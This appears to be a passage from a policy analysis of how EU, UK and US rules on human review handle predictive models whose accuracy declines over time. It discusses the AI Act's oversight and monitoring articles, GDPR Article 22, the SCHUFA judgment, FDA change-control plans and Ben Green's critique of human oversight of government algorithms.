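The Act doesn't limit how many cases a reviewer may handle, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. Six months of logs may also be too little for a lender, which needs the old scores when it finally learns whether borrowers have repaid.

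Article 72 addresses declining performance most directly. The text on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72* page requires providers to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to use the data to evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act. Compliance includes maintaining an appropriate level of accuracy throughout that lifetime. The European Commission's *Recital 155* page gives timely corrective action as one purpose of this monitoring.

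### Later dates and an exemption for unchanged systems

In July 2026 the EU postponed many of these duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Articles 14 and 26, for listed uses such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
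| Article 72 | 2 August 2026 |

Article 72 still applies from its original date, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until the later dates, so providers probably have little to do under Article 72 before then.

The Act also exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. A private lender could therefore keep using an old credit model for years without any of these duties, however inaccurate its scores became, as long as the design stayed the same. A provider that redesigned the model to fix the problem would have to comply with all of them. It is unclear whether ordinary retraining counts as a significant change, which may discourage providers from retraining. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them.

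### When a person's involvement changes the rules

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that another law authorises. When an organisation relies on consent or a contract, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

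Adding a human reviewer can therefore take a decision outside Article 22. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) warns that this gives organisations a reason to add a person who merely approves what the model recommends. European and UK regulators have tried to prevent this with guidance that, as Green describes it, does not count token involvement and treats a decision as automated if people agree with the system too often.

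How often reviewers agree with a model is a poor test of whether their involvement is meaningful when the model is getting worse. Overrides can rise simply because the model makes more errors, so the reviewers' involvement would look more meaningful after the model had declined.

The EU's Court of Justice made Article 22 harder to avoid in a judgment of 7 December 2023 about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The agency argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The agency can therefore still fall under the rule when a bank employee makes the final decision. But the judgment does not address whether the score is still accurate.

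In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with a test of "meaningful human involvement". A decision without it counts as solely automated. Organisations applying the test must consider how far the decision results from profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The Act allows more automated decisions than the old rule did, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about significant automated decisions that affect them and let them comment, ask for human intervention and contest the decision. These safeguards don't apply if the human involvement is meaningful. The test doesn't require evidence that the reviewer improves decisions, either at the start or after the data change.

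The AI Act works differently, because a deployer couldn't escape its duties by adding a human reviewer. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) quotes the European Commission's draft guidelines as saying that human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system is high-risk. The Commission published these *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) for comment in May 2026, so the wording may change.

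### Updates to medical AI in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as devices. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts certain decision-support software if it lets health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images. It doesn't require evidence that professionals catch errors in practice. The FDA's rules on updating devices don't apply to exempt software.

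If software does count as a device, its manufacturer generally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Congress made updates easier in December 2022 by allowing "predetermined change control plans", in which the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. For example, it could retrain a model on data from recent patients and release the new version if it passed the agreed tests.

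Such a plan removes an obstacle to retraining, but it is optional. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their devices. These reports can reveal a declining model only if someone connects the harm to the software, which is difficult when the software failed to raise an alert.

### Green's argument

Green studied 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies about human oversight of algorithms in government. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input, although none of those seven defines it precisely. His argument has four steps:

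1. Policymakers let governments use risky algorithms on the condition that people oversee them. This protects the public only if people can do the job.
2. Most of the evidence suggests that they can't do it reliably.
3. The policies therefore make flawed algorithms look safe without removing their faults, and agencies adopt tools that they should have improved or rejected.
4. When a tool causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer, who had little control over its design or the decision to use it.

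For the second step, Green cites research on automation bias and on explanations that increase people's trust in wrong answers. He also reports that police in London judged facial-recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate, and that US judges often depart from risk scores, but usually to detain people whose scores support release. The judges are also often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score.

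His main example of the third step is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score for the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. The court worried about errors and bias but relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld the sentence of the defendant, Loomis, because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use one that isn't allowed to change any.

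A case in Detroit clearly illustrates the fourth step. Police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial-recognition match. The system's vendors blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the officers because the chief and the vendors chose to use the system.

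Blaming reviewers is even less fair after a distribution shift. An investigator may have followed a score for years because it was accurate, and may have had no way to know that it no longer was. Green doesn't want reviewers to be completely immune from blame, but thinks their responsibility should depend on whether they could reasonably be expected to provide the oversight. *Beyond Automation* (Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues, 2026) discusses a related problem in medicine, which is when a competent doctor should be expected to consider a proven AI tool. If doctors are expected to consider it, they could be blamed for ignoring a good score as well as for following a bad one.

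The third step has the least support. Green shows that officials use human oversight to defend controversial tools, but doesn't show how many agencies would have rejected those tools if they couldn't have promised oversight.

### Replies to Green

Some reviewers do catch faults. Green acknowledges that call workers in Allegheny County overrode many wrong risk scores, but he considers the evidence against human review stronger. The mammography experiments mostly support him. Still, the call workers had information that the model lacked and the authority to act on it, so a rule that guaranteed reviewers both might work better than one that required only a reviewer.

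Another reply is that review has purposes besides accuracy. A person who loses a benefit may want to explain their circumstances to someone who can change the decision, and may feel degraded if nobody will listen. This can justify a right to human review even if reviewers don't reduce the total number of errors. Green accepts that some decisions need individual judgement, but points out that a right to review after the decision requires the person already harmed to seek it. Many people don't know about the right or can't afford to use it. The reply is a good reason to keep appeals, but not to count them as a check on the model.

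Simply removing reviewers would also be dangerous. A government that removed them because they slightly lowered a good model's accuracy would lose their help if the model got worse. This limits Green's second step, because people who oversee a good model poorly may still be useful when the model is bad. It isn't really an objection to Green, though, since he also rejects leaving algorithms to run alone.

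### Oversight by institutions

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify an algorithm before using it, in two stages.

In the first, the agency writes a report on whether the algorithm is suitable. Some uses would be banned outright, and Green includes facial recognition by police among them. For the others, the answer depends on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

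| | Little need for individual judgement | Great need for individual judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People alone |
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

If the agency wants people to work with the algorithm, it must also show that they can oversee it. Green suggests testing this first with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then with the professionals who would use the algorithm.

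In the second stage, the agency publishes the report, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve the algorithm. For cities, Green suggests following a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires departments to get the city council's approval for surveillance technology after a public meeting. National agencies could invite public comments, as US agencies do with new regulations.

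The AI Act includes a weaker version of this. Before first using certain high-risk systems, public bodies and some companies must assess the effects on fundamental rights and describe their arrangements for human oversight. They must send the results to a regulator and update the assessment if it goes out of date. But in Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, the article that sets out these duties does not require them to test whether the oversight works or to get the public's approval.

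Green's proposal would prevent some bad tools from entering use, but approval can go out of date too. Reviewers who correct 40% of a model's errors in a test may correct far fewer when the errors change. Green wants agencies to keep monitoring after approval, for example by tracking overrides to look for racial disparities, but this would not cover cases that reviewers never see. Agencies could add random audits and make approval expire after a fixed period.

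### A reviewer who sees only flagged cases

In the card example, a new kind of fraud raised missed frauds from 40 to 135 a day, while the alerts looked almost the same to investigators. None of the AI Act duties above would help, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

An EU payment rule comes closer to protecting people when models degrade. Banks normally have to ask for extra proof of identity when someone pays online. A bank that skips this step for payments it considers low-risk must calculate its fraud rate every quarter, including fraud in payments that nobody reviewed. If the rate exceeds a set limit for two quarters in a row, the bank must stop skipping the step. But the rate is based on the value of the payments, so many small subscription frauds would hardly affect it. It also leaves out fraud the bank never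 learns about.

A hospital is a better test of the AI Act. Suppose an emergency department uses a system to score arriving patients, and a senior doctor immediately reviews only the patients it flags. The mix of patients then changes, and the system gives low scores to more people who are seriously ill. Assume the Act's duties fully apply.

| Duty | Would it expose the missed patients? |
|---|---|
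| Let the doctor override or stop the system (Article 14) | Not by itself, because the doctor sees only flagged patients |
| Use competent, trained reviewers (Article 26) | No, for the same reason |
| Check that input data are representative (Article 26) | Only if the change is visible in the inputs |
| Monitor the system according to its instructions (Article 26) | Only if the instructions include checks on unflagged patients |
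| Report serious incidents (Article 26) | Only after serious harm, and if staff connect it to the score |
| Collect performance data throughout the system's life (Article 72) | Yes, if the data include what happened to unflagged patients |
| Let people contest automated decisions (GDPR and UK law) | Rarely, because patients are unlikely to know that a low score delayed their care |

Article 72 is the most promising of these. The wording quoted above doesn't explicitly require providers to collect outcomes for unflagged patients, but there is a strong argument that they need to, because they have to evaluate whether the system is still accurate enough, and results for flagged patients alone can't show how many others the system missed. Providers would usually depend on the hospital for this information, so their instructions should tell the hospital to follow up a random sample of patients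 with low scores.

The Commission could make this explicit in its guidance on monitoring plans, which is due by 2 September 2027. An earlier version of the Act would have let it impose a binding template, but the European Union removed that power in July 2026 to give providers more flexibility. The new template will be voluntary, so a provider could choose a plan that tracks only alerts and overrides, and a regulator would have to decide whether that was enough.
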